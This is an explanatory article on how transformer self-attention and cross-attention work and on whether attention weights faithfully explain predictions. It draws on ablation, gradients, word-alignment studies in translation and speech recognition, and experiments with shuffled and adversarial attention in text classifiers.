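# What attention weights show about how transformers combine information across tokens

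## How self-attention builds a word's representation from other words

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a representation of each one as a vector of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, where older networks already used attention as an extra component. Large language models such as GPT-3 and Llama are transformers that use these representations to predict the next token.

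Self-attention is the step in which information passes between tokens. For each token, the model takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can draw on, and adds the result to that token's current vector. The weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that anyone who can run the model's code can print, which explains much of their appeal. If the weight from "bank" to "river" is 0.67, it looks as though the model used "river" to determine which kind of bank the writer meant. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that their design might also make models more interpretable, and many of the weight patterns they inspected seemed related to sentence structure. How much the weights reveal depends on how the model computes them and what it does with them afterwards.

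### From a token to an attention weight

A transformer starts from a table with one learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, compares this vector to a dictionary entry that lists every sense of the word. The attention formula contains nothing about word order, so the original transformer adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the token's first representation, written hᵢ for the token at position i.

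Each attention head, the unit that carries out one round of averaging, multiplies this representation by three learned matrices:

- query: qᵢ = W_Q hᵢ
- key: kᵢ = W_K hᵢ
- value: vᵢ = W_V hᵢ

The query is usually described as what a position looks for, the key as what it is matched on, and the value as what it passes on. These descriptions are memory aids. Training adjusts the matrices to improve predictions, and the resulting vectors need not have a meaning that a person could put into words.

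The head then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j it may use, and gets an attention score:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

The dot product multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing it by the square root of dₖ, the number of components in a query or key, keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product would have variance dₖ. With the 64 components that Vaswani and colleagues used, scores would typically be about 8 away from zero, and the division reduces that to about 1. They suspected that unscaled scores would push the next step into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which hampers training.

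That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

The sum runs over all the positions that position i may use. The weights for one query are therefore positive and add up to 1, so a head cannot give zero weight to every position. The weights look like probabilities, but reading them that way takes further assumptions. They are also relative, so a token's weight can fall only because another token's score rose.

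Models that generate text learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, so a position must not use later tokens. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The position of "bank" can therefore use "river" in "the river bank" but not in "the bank of the river", where only positions from "river" onwards can combine the two words. Models built for reading text rather than generating it, such as BERT, have no causal mask and use context on both sides.

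### From the weights to a prediction

The head's result at position i is the weighted sum of the values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions as the rows of matrices Q, K and V gives the formula in its best-known form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

A causal model adds the mask to the scores before softmax, which acts on each row separately. Another learned matrix, the output projection W_O, maps the result back to the full width of the model's representations.

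A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. A single head can take only one average per position, which blurs together whatever it collects, whereas several heads can weight the same sentence differently. The original transformer split a width of 512 among 8 heads. Chedid (2026) notes in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that GPT-3's largest version splits a width of 12,288 among 96 heads of 128 components each.

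*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites this arithmetic in a form that is easier to analyse. The textbook version joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, W_O. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's result separately by its own slice of W_O and adding up the outputs. In this form, a head does two separable things. W_Q and W_K determine which tokens it draws from, while W_V and W_O determine what it takes from them and how it writes that to its output. Attention weights show only which tokens the head draws from.

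The layer adds the heads' outputs to the vector already at the position. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

After attention comes the feed-forward block, which works on each position by itself. In the original design it was

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

so it expands the vector (from 512 components to 2,048), sets negative entries to zero, and shrinks it again. The model adds this output to the residual stream as well. No information crosses from one token to another here, but the block can change beyond recognition what attention has just brought in.

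Layer normalisation keeps a vector's components in range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift. The original transformer normalised after each block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that modern models consistently normalise before each block, and that some, such as Llama 2, don't subtract the mean.

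The original translation model stacks 6 such layers in each half, and GPT-3 stacks 96. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "river" already contains information from other tokens, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Since every head and every feed-forward block only adds to the residual stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final scores as a sum with one term per component. The sum is exact only if one treats the divisor in the normalisation as a constant. It also covers only direct effects, leaving out what a component does by changing the input of later ones.

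Not every current model uses this kind of attention in every layer. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 documented model releases and found growing use of hybrids, which mix different kinds of layer. Sparse attention weighs only a selected subset of the earlier tokens. Linear attention and state space layers combine earlier tokens into a running state from which individual tokens can no longer be retrieved, so they produce no softmax weights to inspect. The strongest open-weight models still have layers that retrieve separate tokens, and what follows applies to those layers.

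### A worked example: "the river bank"

For example, one attention head at the position of "bank" might give scores of 2 to "river", 0 to "the" and 1 to "bank" itself. In this example, each value vector has only two components, the first for money and the second for water. The components in real models don't have such labels, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
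|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 2) | (0, 1.33) |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| bank | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (2, 1) | (0.49, 0.24) |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (0.49, 1.58) |

The value of "bank" alone leans towards money by two to one. The head's output leans towards water by about three to one.

The vector for "bank" keeps some of its financial sense because the layer adds the head's output to what was already there. Assume for simplicity that the output projection changes nothing and that the residual stream at "bank" held (2, 1) before this step. Adding the head's output gives (2.49, 2.58), which moves the word from mostly financial to roughly balanced, with a slight tilt toward the riverside sense. Further heads or layers would have to complete the shift. Attention has mixed some information from "river" into the vector for "bank", but whether the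 model has understood the phrase depends on how later layers use that mixture.

### Three meanings of "the model attended to this word"

The sentence "the model attended to 'river'" can stand for any of these claims:

- **Weight:** the head gave "river" a large attention weight.
- **Contribution:** "river" supplied much of the head's output.
- **Dependence:** the final prediction would have been different without "river".

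In the example, tokens with higher attention weights also contribute more to the output. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measures a token's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the length of its projected value relative to the length of the output, and the cosine of the angle between those two vectors. The contributions add up to 1, and a token whose projected value points against the output has a negative contribution. Here the contributions are 0.77 for "river", 0.23 for "bank" and 0 for "the".

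If the score of "the" rises from 0 to 4, its weight jumps to 0.84 and the weight of "river" drops to 0.11. The output becomes (0.08, 0.27), which is much shorter than before but points in exactly the same direction. Because the value of "the" is zero, it still contributes nothing to the output and only reduces the weight on the other tokens. This example is simplified, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone show heads of Llama-3.1-8B in which the first token takes a large share of the weight and adds very little to the output. Weights can also mislead when two tokens have equal values. Chedid shows that moving an amount δ of weight from one token to another changes the output by δ(v₁ − v₂), so if the two values are equal, the output is the same however the head divides the weight between them.

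A word can also contribute heavily to a head's output without the prediction depending on it. Suppose the next step of the model uses only the money component. "River" still makes up 77% of the head's output, but removing its value leaves the money component at 0.49, so the prediction doesn't change. In a real network, the prediction could also stay the same because a later layer cancels the head's output or another head supplies the same information.

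A prediction may also depend heavily on a word to which a given head gave almost no weight, because another head attended to it or because a neighbouring position had taken in its information a few layers earlier. A small weight on a very long value vector can also contribute more to the head's output than a large weight on a short one.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

When someone highlights the heavily weighted words in a sentence, they are usually trying to explain the model's answer, inferring from the weights that the answer depended on those words. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They consider confusing the two dangerous, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend,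 along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about how the model made the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

The "bank" example is plausible even without a test because a person would also look at "river", which is a reason to be careful with it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because people who could tell would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on its decisions.

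A common quick way to test an explanation is to compare the words it highlights with those that human annotators marked as evidence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that a method can match the annotators perfectly and still be unfaithful if the model relied on something else. They prefer a protocol that tests explanations against the model's behaviour. Researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, such as a telltale word, confirm that the model uses it, and then check whether the explanation finds it.

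Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that an explanation can be strictly faithful. Explanations simplify, so some inputs will always expose a mismatch, and a single counterexample proves little. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. This seems the right standard for attention weights, which could be a fair guide in one head and useless in another.

### Ablation and gradients

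Ablation is one of the two methods researchers mostly use to test whether a prediction depended on a word. It removes or blanks part of the input and measures how the output changes. If f(x) is the probability the model gives to its answer, the importance of token i is f(x) minus the probability of that answer after token i is removed. Researchers can also ablate a head or a whole layer. Ablation can test explanations too, because if an explanation ranks words faithfully, removing the highest-ranked ones should cause a large drop in probability. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran tests of this type, raw attention weights did worse than all three measures that also took the values into account.

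The effect of removing, or ablating, a word can depend on how it is removed. In the "bank" example, setting the value of "the" to zero changes nothing, since it is already zero. Deleting "the" before the softmax instead raises the remaining weights to 0.73 and 0.27, and the output grows from (0.49, 1.58) to (0.54, 1.73).

Researchers who ablate components inside the network must also choose what to replace the output with. Many use zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model rather than a neutral one. Alternatives include the component's average output, its output on a different input, and a constant chosen to do the least damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that results also vary with the metric and the reference data, and that papers often don't state these choices.

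However the input is altered, the result tends to be unlike the inputs the model was trained on. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider a model trained to label single words as positive or negative, where a word's importance is measured by replacing it with a special mask token. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the training data. That output comes largely from the model's initial weights and other settings of the training run. Hase and colleagues stress that the measured change is real, since both the input and the output changed. But people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and part of this score depends on the random seed. Their remedy is to train the model on inputs with most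 tokens removed as well, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. This does not help with a model that somebody else has already trained.

An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that replacing models' attention weights with uniform ones lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average on familiar kinds of data, but had a substantial effect on unfamiliar data. The paper suggests that backup mechanisms compensated for the loss when the inputs were familiar. If so, an ablation that has no effect is only weak evidence that the component plays no part.

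Gradient methods don't remove any tokens, so they avoid creating unnatural inputs. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. Researchers use the gradient's length as a measure of the token's importance, or multiply the gradient by the token's vector to estimate how much the token contributed to the output. One backward pass gives the gradients for every token, whereas ablation needs a new run for each removal.

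A drawback of gradients is that they are local, as Sarpong and Commey illustrate with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises f by 0.993, practically its whole range. But the curve has flattened out by x = 1, where its slope is only 0.034, so a gradient taken there makes x look almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the path from 0 to 1, recovers the full 0.993. However, its result depends on the starting point the user chooses for the path.

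The softmax flattens out in the same way. The slope of a weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is 0.22 for "river" in the example. Had the score of "river" been 8, its weight would have been 0.999 and the slope about 0.001. Deleting "river" would still have changed the head's output from (0.00, 2.00), which is almost all water, to (1.46, 0.73), which is mostly money, so the small slope would have understated the word's effect. *AtP* (2024), a paper on using gradients to estimate the effects of interventions, identifies saturated attention as one reason such estimates miss components. Its fix is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

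Gradient size and ablation can give opposite estimates of a component's importance. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compared the two measures on the components of transformers trained on two tasks. Some components in later layers had small gradients but large effects when ablated, while some in earlier layers had large gradients but small effects. Ablating those early components together did 14 times the damage that the single ablations had predicted. The single ablations had understated their importance because the remaining components compensated for the one removed.

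## Word alignment in machine translation

A bilingual reader can usually link each translated word to the word it comes from in the original. Researchers call a set of these links a word alignment and can compare a translation model's attention weights with it. If the weights are highest on the words people link, they are a plausible explanation of the translation, though not necessarily a faithful one.

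### Attention before the transformer

Early neural translators squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length and wrote the translation from that. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, especially for long sentences. Their English-to-French translator keeps a vector for every source word instead. It uses recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a running state. One reads the sentence from the left and another from the right, and their two states at word j, joined end to end, form the vector hⱼ. Before writing target word i, the decoder (the part that produces the translation) compares its latest state sᵢ₋₁ with every source vector:

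eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

Here, a is a small feed-forward network trained with the rest of the model. A softmax turns its scores into weights αᵢⱼ, and the decoder uses the weighted average of the source vectors to predict the next word. The new model scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while a fixed-vector model with the same training scored 17.82.

The softmax and the weighted average are the same as in a self-attention head, where the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. But here the query comes from the translation in progress, and the vectors to match and average come from the source sentence. This is now called cross-attention, and the decoder layers of the original transformer use it alongside self-attention.

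Cross-attention weights form a grid with a row for each target word and a column for each source word, the same layout one could use to draw a word alignment. Bahdanau and colleagues encouraged readers to see the weights as alignments by treating αᵢⱼ as the probability that target word i "is aligned to, or translated from" source word j. They printed four of these grids as heat maps. Most of the bright cells lie along the diagonal, and the exceptions make sense given the differences in word order between English and French. For example, when the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", the weight for "économique" on "Economic", and the weight for "européenne" on "European".

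The weights in one of Bahdanau and colleagues' examples are harder to read as a word alignment. For the "l'" in "l'homme", the model put weight on both "the" and "man". They counted this as a strength, since the form of a French article depends on the noun after it. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, a 2022 tutorial, classes the link to "man" as spurious, because "l'" does not translate "man".

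Four heat maps could not show how often attention weights match a word alignment, and neither could the examples that Vaswani and colleagues inspected in the transformer.

### Alignment error rate

To score attention weights against an alignment, researchers usually link each target word to the source word with the largest weight. Human annotators disagree about some links, so the reference can have two sets. As *Smoothing parameter estimation framework for IBM word alignment models* (2016) explains, the sure links S are those every annotator chose, and the possible links P are those at least one annotator chose. P therefore includes S. The standard measure, alignment error rate (AER), goes back to the work of Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, and its authors' earlier papers. If A is the set of proposed links,

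AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars count the links in a set. Lower is better, and zero means that the proposal includes every sure link and nothing outside P.

Suppose a model translates "the man sleeps" as "l'homme dort". The annotators mark three sure links (l'–the, homme–man, dort–sleeps) and one that is only possible (l'–man). If the weights for "l'" peak on "man" and those for "homme" and "dort" peak on the correct words, two of the three proposed links are sure and all three are possible, so AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 17%. If the weights for "dort" instead peak on "the", AER rises to 1 − (1 + 2)/(3 + 3), or 50%.

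This procedure ignores the size of the largest weight, so 0.4 counts the same as 0.99. It also links every target word to a source word, even when the target word translates nothing in the source.

### Recurrent translators

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the attention weights of recurrent translation models in six language directions with word alignments from fast-align. Fast-align is a statistical program that infers alignments from large numbers of translated sentences. In five of the six directions, the source word with the largest weight matched fast-align's alignment for 72.5% to 78.0% of target words, and the aligned source words received 59.7% to 65.0% of the total weight.

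From German to English, the match was only 14.9%. In the sentence Koehn and Knowles show, every weight appears to be one position off, although the translation quality was high. They knew of no intuitive explanation and had seen an equally large divergence with other training data.

One possible explanation is that the decoder got information about the right source word from the position next to it. In a recurrent encoder, each source vector contains information about the whole sentence, especially nearby words, so a model could learn to get information about a word from its neighbour's vector. The weights would then correctly show which position the decoder drew from, and an observer's only mistake would be to assume that the information was about the word at that position.

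Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, trained two recurrent translation models and compared their attention with human alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs. One model fed the result of each attention step into the next. Its attention had an alignment error rate of 37%, compared with 60% for the model without this feedback and 31% for the statistical aligner GIZA++.

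In the better version, the aligned words received 54% of the attention weight overall, with 68% when the model was producing nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles. By a measure that uses all the weights, attention differed from the human alignment almost twice as much for verbs as for nouns, yet the model predicted verbs better than nouns.

Of the weight that missed the aligned word, 16% went to adverbs, including negation, and 9% each went to auxiliaries, subjects and objects. These words could help translate a verb. German "läuft", for example, may become "walks" if the subject is a person and "runs" if it is a machine, so the verb alone does not determine the translation.

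Ghader and Monz conclude that verbs require attention to other words, mainly because attention outside the alignment correlated only weakly with poor predictions for verbs. This shows that such attention did little harm, but not that it helped. Verbs may also be easier to predict for other reasons, such as the English words the model has already generated. Punctuation received 14% of the attention weight outside the alignment for verbs and 28% for conjunctions, which is hard to explain as useful context.

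Ghader and Monz review earlier attempts to train attention to follow alignments. One of these brought large gains on e-commerce text full of product names but little improvement on other text. This gives some indirect support to the idea that close alignment matters more for nouns than for other words.

### Transformer translators

A transformer has several layers of cross-attention, which can give different alignments. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, added up the weights of all heads in each layer of a six-layer transformer and linked each target word to the source word with the largest total. Their baseline, which requires no translation model, linked words that occur together unusually often in the training sentences.

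| Method | AER, Chinese–English | AER, German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 73.3% | 88.4% |
| Attention, layer 2 | 52.7% | 72.1% |
| Attention, layer 3 | 45.2% | 56.7% |
| Attention, layer 4 | 51.2% | 54.0% |
| Attention, layer 5 | 86.9% | 82.4% |
| Attention, layer 6 | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| Co-occurrence baseline | 65.7% | 53.0% |
| Blanking source words | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| fast-align | 36.6% | 26.6% |

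The middle layers align words best, but for German–English even layer 4 aligns them slightly less accurately than counting co-occurrences does. In layer 6, the largest weight is almost always on the wrong word. Li and colleagues suggest that the higher layers match phrases or larger units of meaning rather than single words. Every decoder layer also draws on the encoder's final output, in which self-attention has already mixed information between the source words.

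The row for blanking source words comes from an ablation by Li and colleagues. They replaced one source word's embedding with zeros, measured how far the probability of a target word fell, and linked the target word to the source word whose removal lowered that probability most. These links were closer to the human alignment than those from any layer's weights. So the model depended on roughly the words a person would expect more often than its attention weights indicated.

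The ablation still aligned worse than fast-align. To find out why, Li and colleagues also blanked words that the model had already generated. About 30% of target words depended more on one of these than on any source word. In "Zheng he is a world famous navigator", for example, the model predicted "a" mainly from "is". The "a" has no Chinese counterpart, so a method that must align it to a source word will always make an error. In Chinese–English, AER was 63% for words that depended more on a previous target word, compared with 33% for words that depended more on the source.

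The models made more mistakes when they depended on the wrong source word. The Chinese–English model failed to rank the reference word first 35% of the time when the ablation link was right and 49% of the time when it was wrong. For German–English, the figures were 24% and 36%. This is again a correlation, and some words may be hard both to align and to translate.

Other researchers have extracted better alignments from transformers. In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) report that cross-attention weights capture accurate alignments, which their method can read without retraining the model. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) reports cleaner alignments when the analysis includes the length of the vector that each weight multiplies. According to *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word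 Alignment* (2019), averaging all the attention weights gave an alignment error rate of 50.9%, even after combining both translation directions, while adding an attention layer for alignment reduced it to 27.1%. A poor score may therefore come from the choice of layers and heads, or from the way the weights are read.

Attention weights can also be informative about a prediction when they don't align words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* that misaligned weight mostly falls on uninformative source tokens. They argue that the model uses these tokens to control how much the source sentence contributes compared with the words it has already generated. If so, a large weight on such a token counts as an alignment error but still indicates that the model is taking little from the source at that step.

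### Timing words in speech recognition

Speech recognisers use cross-attention too, and here researchers can measure alignment errors in milliseconds. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is a transformer whose encoder turns a recording into one vector for every 20 ms of sound, and whose decoder writes the transcript. If a token's weights are concentrated on a few of these frames, the speaker probably said it around then. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, describe the usual way to turn the weights into word times:

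1. Run the decoder and collect each head's weights in a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each audio frame.
2. Choose heads that seem to follow the audio and average their grids.
3. Use dynamic time warping to find the best path through the averaged grid. The path may never go backwards, and it gives each token a stretch of frames with a start and an end.

In their version, the lowest cost of reaching token i at frame j is

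Qᵢⱼ = min(Qᵢ₋₁,ⱼ, Qᵢ,ⱼ₋₁, Qᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁) − Āᵢⱼ / ‖Āⱼ‖

where Āᵢⱼ is the averaged weight and ‖Āⱼ‖ is the length of column j. Heavily weighted cells lower the cost, so the path runs through them where it can. The ban on going backwards suits speech, since a transcript follows the order of the sounds. It also means that the result will look orderly even if the weights do not.

Alignment accuracy depends heavily on which heads are used. Yeh and colleagues tested the 384 heads of Whisper's medium-sized model on TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences with hand-marked boundaries. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of predicted word ends that were right with the share of true word ends that were found, and allowed an error of 50 ms. Averaging all the heads scored 42.4. Using only the ten heads with the most concentrated weights for each recording raised the score to 80.7. The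 single best head for each recording scored 90.4, close to the 91.0 of the Montreal Forced Aligner, a conventional program that does not use attention. But finding that head required the true boundaries, which would not be available in practice, so 90.4 is an upper limit for choosing one head per recording. These Whisper scores came from feeding the transcript to the decoder letter by letter. With Whisper's usual tokens, which are often whole words, the best head scored only 76.0.

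Two benchmarks from 2026 show large errors in Whisper-based word timing. In *FA-Bench*, Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper's own word times on clean TIMIT recordings were off by 148.0 ms on average, mostly because they were too early. Stable-ts, a tool that aligns a known transcript through Whisper's cross-attention, was off by 96.8 ms, and the Montreal aligner by 21.8 ms. Chu, Dong and colleagues' company sells one of the ranked aligners, but Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, found a similar gap on a larger set of TIMIT recordings. Stable-ts was off by 77.5 ms and placed 20.6% of boundaries within 20 ms of the human mark, while the Montreal aligner was off by 19.1 ms and placed 68.2% within that range. For comparison, Zolkepli cites a study of conversational speech in which four human transcribers placed word boundaries 26 ms apart on average.

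Zolkepli also tried to get the most accurate times possible from the attention weights of a larger Whisper model. Using the three best of its 640 heads and removing their constant delay cut the error to 41.2 ms. When Zolkepli instead trained the same model on human-marked boundaries to predict the times directly, the error fell to 10.5 ms. Some of that gain came from learning TIMIT's labelling conventions, since the training data included other speakers from the same collection. But the error was still only 12.3 ms when Zolkepli trained only the decoder. The encoder's vectors therefore already held much more precise timing information than even the best heads' attention weights revealed.

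## Text classifiers whose attention weights were replaced

Text classifiers allow a more direct test of attention weights than translation models do. Many have a single attention step whose output feeds directly into the layer that makes the decision. Researchers can replace the attention weights in a trained model, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the decision changes. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that it often doesn't, which started a long dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions.

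### Jain and Wallace's classifiers

Their main model reads a text with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, running in both directions. It then averages the token vectors hₜ with softmax weights αₜ, much as Bahdanau and colleagues' translator does:

z = Σₜ αₜhₜ

In a two-class task, the probability of the positive class is σ(θ · z), where θ is a learned vector and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The model has no separate value matrix, so hₜ itself acts as the value.

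Jain and Wallace trained such models on twelve tasks. Seven were two-way classifications:

- positive or negative sentiment in single sentences (SST) and in film reviews (IMDB)
- tweets that do or don't mention a bad reaction to a drug
- newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball
- business or world news
- hospital discharge summaries with or without a diabetes diagnosis
- summaries for patients with chronic or acute anaemia

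Four more were question-answering tasks, one built from CNN news articles and three from bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories. In the last task, SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

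### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace ranked the tokens of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when that token is deleted. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is based on the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. A τ of 0.34 means that they agree on about two thirds of the pairs.

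They repeated the comparison with a simpler encoder that transforms each word's embedding separately, so no information passes between words before the attention step. In the table, a slash separates the averages for different predicted classes.

| Task | Average tokens | Weights and gradients, LSTM | Weights and leave-one-out, LSTM | Weights and gradients, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
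| IMDB | 179 | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.68 |
| Drug reactions | 20 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.07 / 0.21 | 0.06 / 0.20 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Business or world news | 36 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.43 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.45 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
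| bAbI 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| bAbI 2 | 67 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| bAbI 3 | 421 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.31 / 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.16 / 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.58 / 0.57 |

With the LSTM, no average reaches 0.5, and for the second bAbI task the weights are unrelated to either gradients or leave-one-out scores. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure gives the true importance. But for the LSTM, the two measures agree with each other better than either does with the weights, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

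One weakness of τ is that it counts the order of the many unimportant words in a long text, and that order may be mostly noise. Jain and Wallace answer that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and that attention weights had a much higher τ in models without the LSTM.

That second comparison also suggests why the LSTM's weights did badly. Deleting a word measures that word's effect, but the attention weight applies to the vector at the word's position, which also contains information about other words. The weights may therefore indicate fairly well which vectors mattered, even though they are a poor guide to which words did. Koehn and Knowles's German–English translator, whose weights were all one position off, may have had the same problem.

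### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In the next experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors hₜ and changed only the weights. They randomly reassigned each text's weights among its tokens 100 times and took the median change in the output. For one negative film review, shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006, although the heat map of the original weights makes "waste" look largely responsible for the prediction. Across the datasets, shuffling made little difference for many texts in which one token had a large weight.

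The diabetes task was an exception. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace think a few words in these summaries signal the diagnosis very reliably, so the prediction changes when the model gives them too little weight.

They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged. They called these adversarial weights. To measure how far apart two sets of weights α and β are, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

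JSD(α, β) = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ βₜ ln(βₜ/mₜ), where mₜ = (αₜ + βₜ)/2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when no token has weight in both. For each text, an optimiser searched for several sets of weights as far as possible from the original and from each other. The model's output could change by at most 0.01 in classification and SNLI, and by 0.05 in question answering.

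For many texts, the search found weights almost as far from the originals as possible. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. In examples from the other tasks, the output changed by only 0.005 for an SST sentence, 0.001 for a post about baseball, 0.006 for a news article, 0.002 for an SNLI pair and 0.003 for a bAbI question. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when an original weight was large. Diabetes was again the exception, since for summaries that the model had classed as positive, the weights could differ much less from the originals without noticeably changing the output.

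Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map crediting a prediction to particular words is misleading if the model could make the same prediction with a very different heat map. The first version of their paper added that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible. The later version drops this sentence and limits the main findings to models with recurrent encoders.

### Why different weights can give the same prediction

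Chedid's result about equal values applies to these classifiers too. Moving weight d from token 2 to token 1 changes z by d(h₁ − h₂), which is zero if h₁ and h₂ are equal.

A classifier uses z only through the score θ · z, which changes by d(θ · h₁ − θ · h₂) when attention weight d moves from h₂ to h₁. So the output stays the same if h₁ and h₂ have the same score, even if the vectors differ.

With three or more tokens, changes to the weights can also cancel each other out. A text of T tokens has T weights, and keeping both their sum at 1 and θ · z the same generally leaves T − 2 independent ways to change them, or 177 for an average IMDB review of 179 tokens. Softmax weights are all positive, so small changes in each of these directions are always possible. How large the changes can be before a weight reaches zero depends on the vectors.

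An invented three-word example shows the encoder's effect. Both columns of scores start from a clearly negative prediction. In the first column, the encoder has spread the negative signal from "waste" to the neighbouring words, while in the second only "waste" carries it.

| | Original weight | New weight | Score with context | Score without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waste | 0.80 | 0.05 | −4.8 | −6.0 |
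| was | 0.10 | 0.90 | −4.6 | 0 |
| movie | 0.10 | 0.05 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Probability of "positive", original weights | | | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Probability of "positive", new weights | | | 0.010 | 0.43 |

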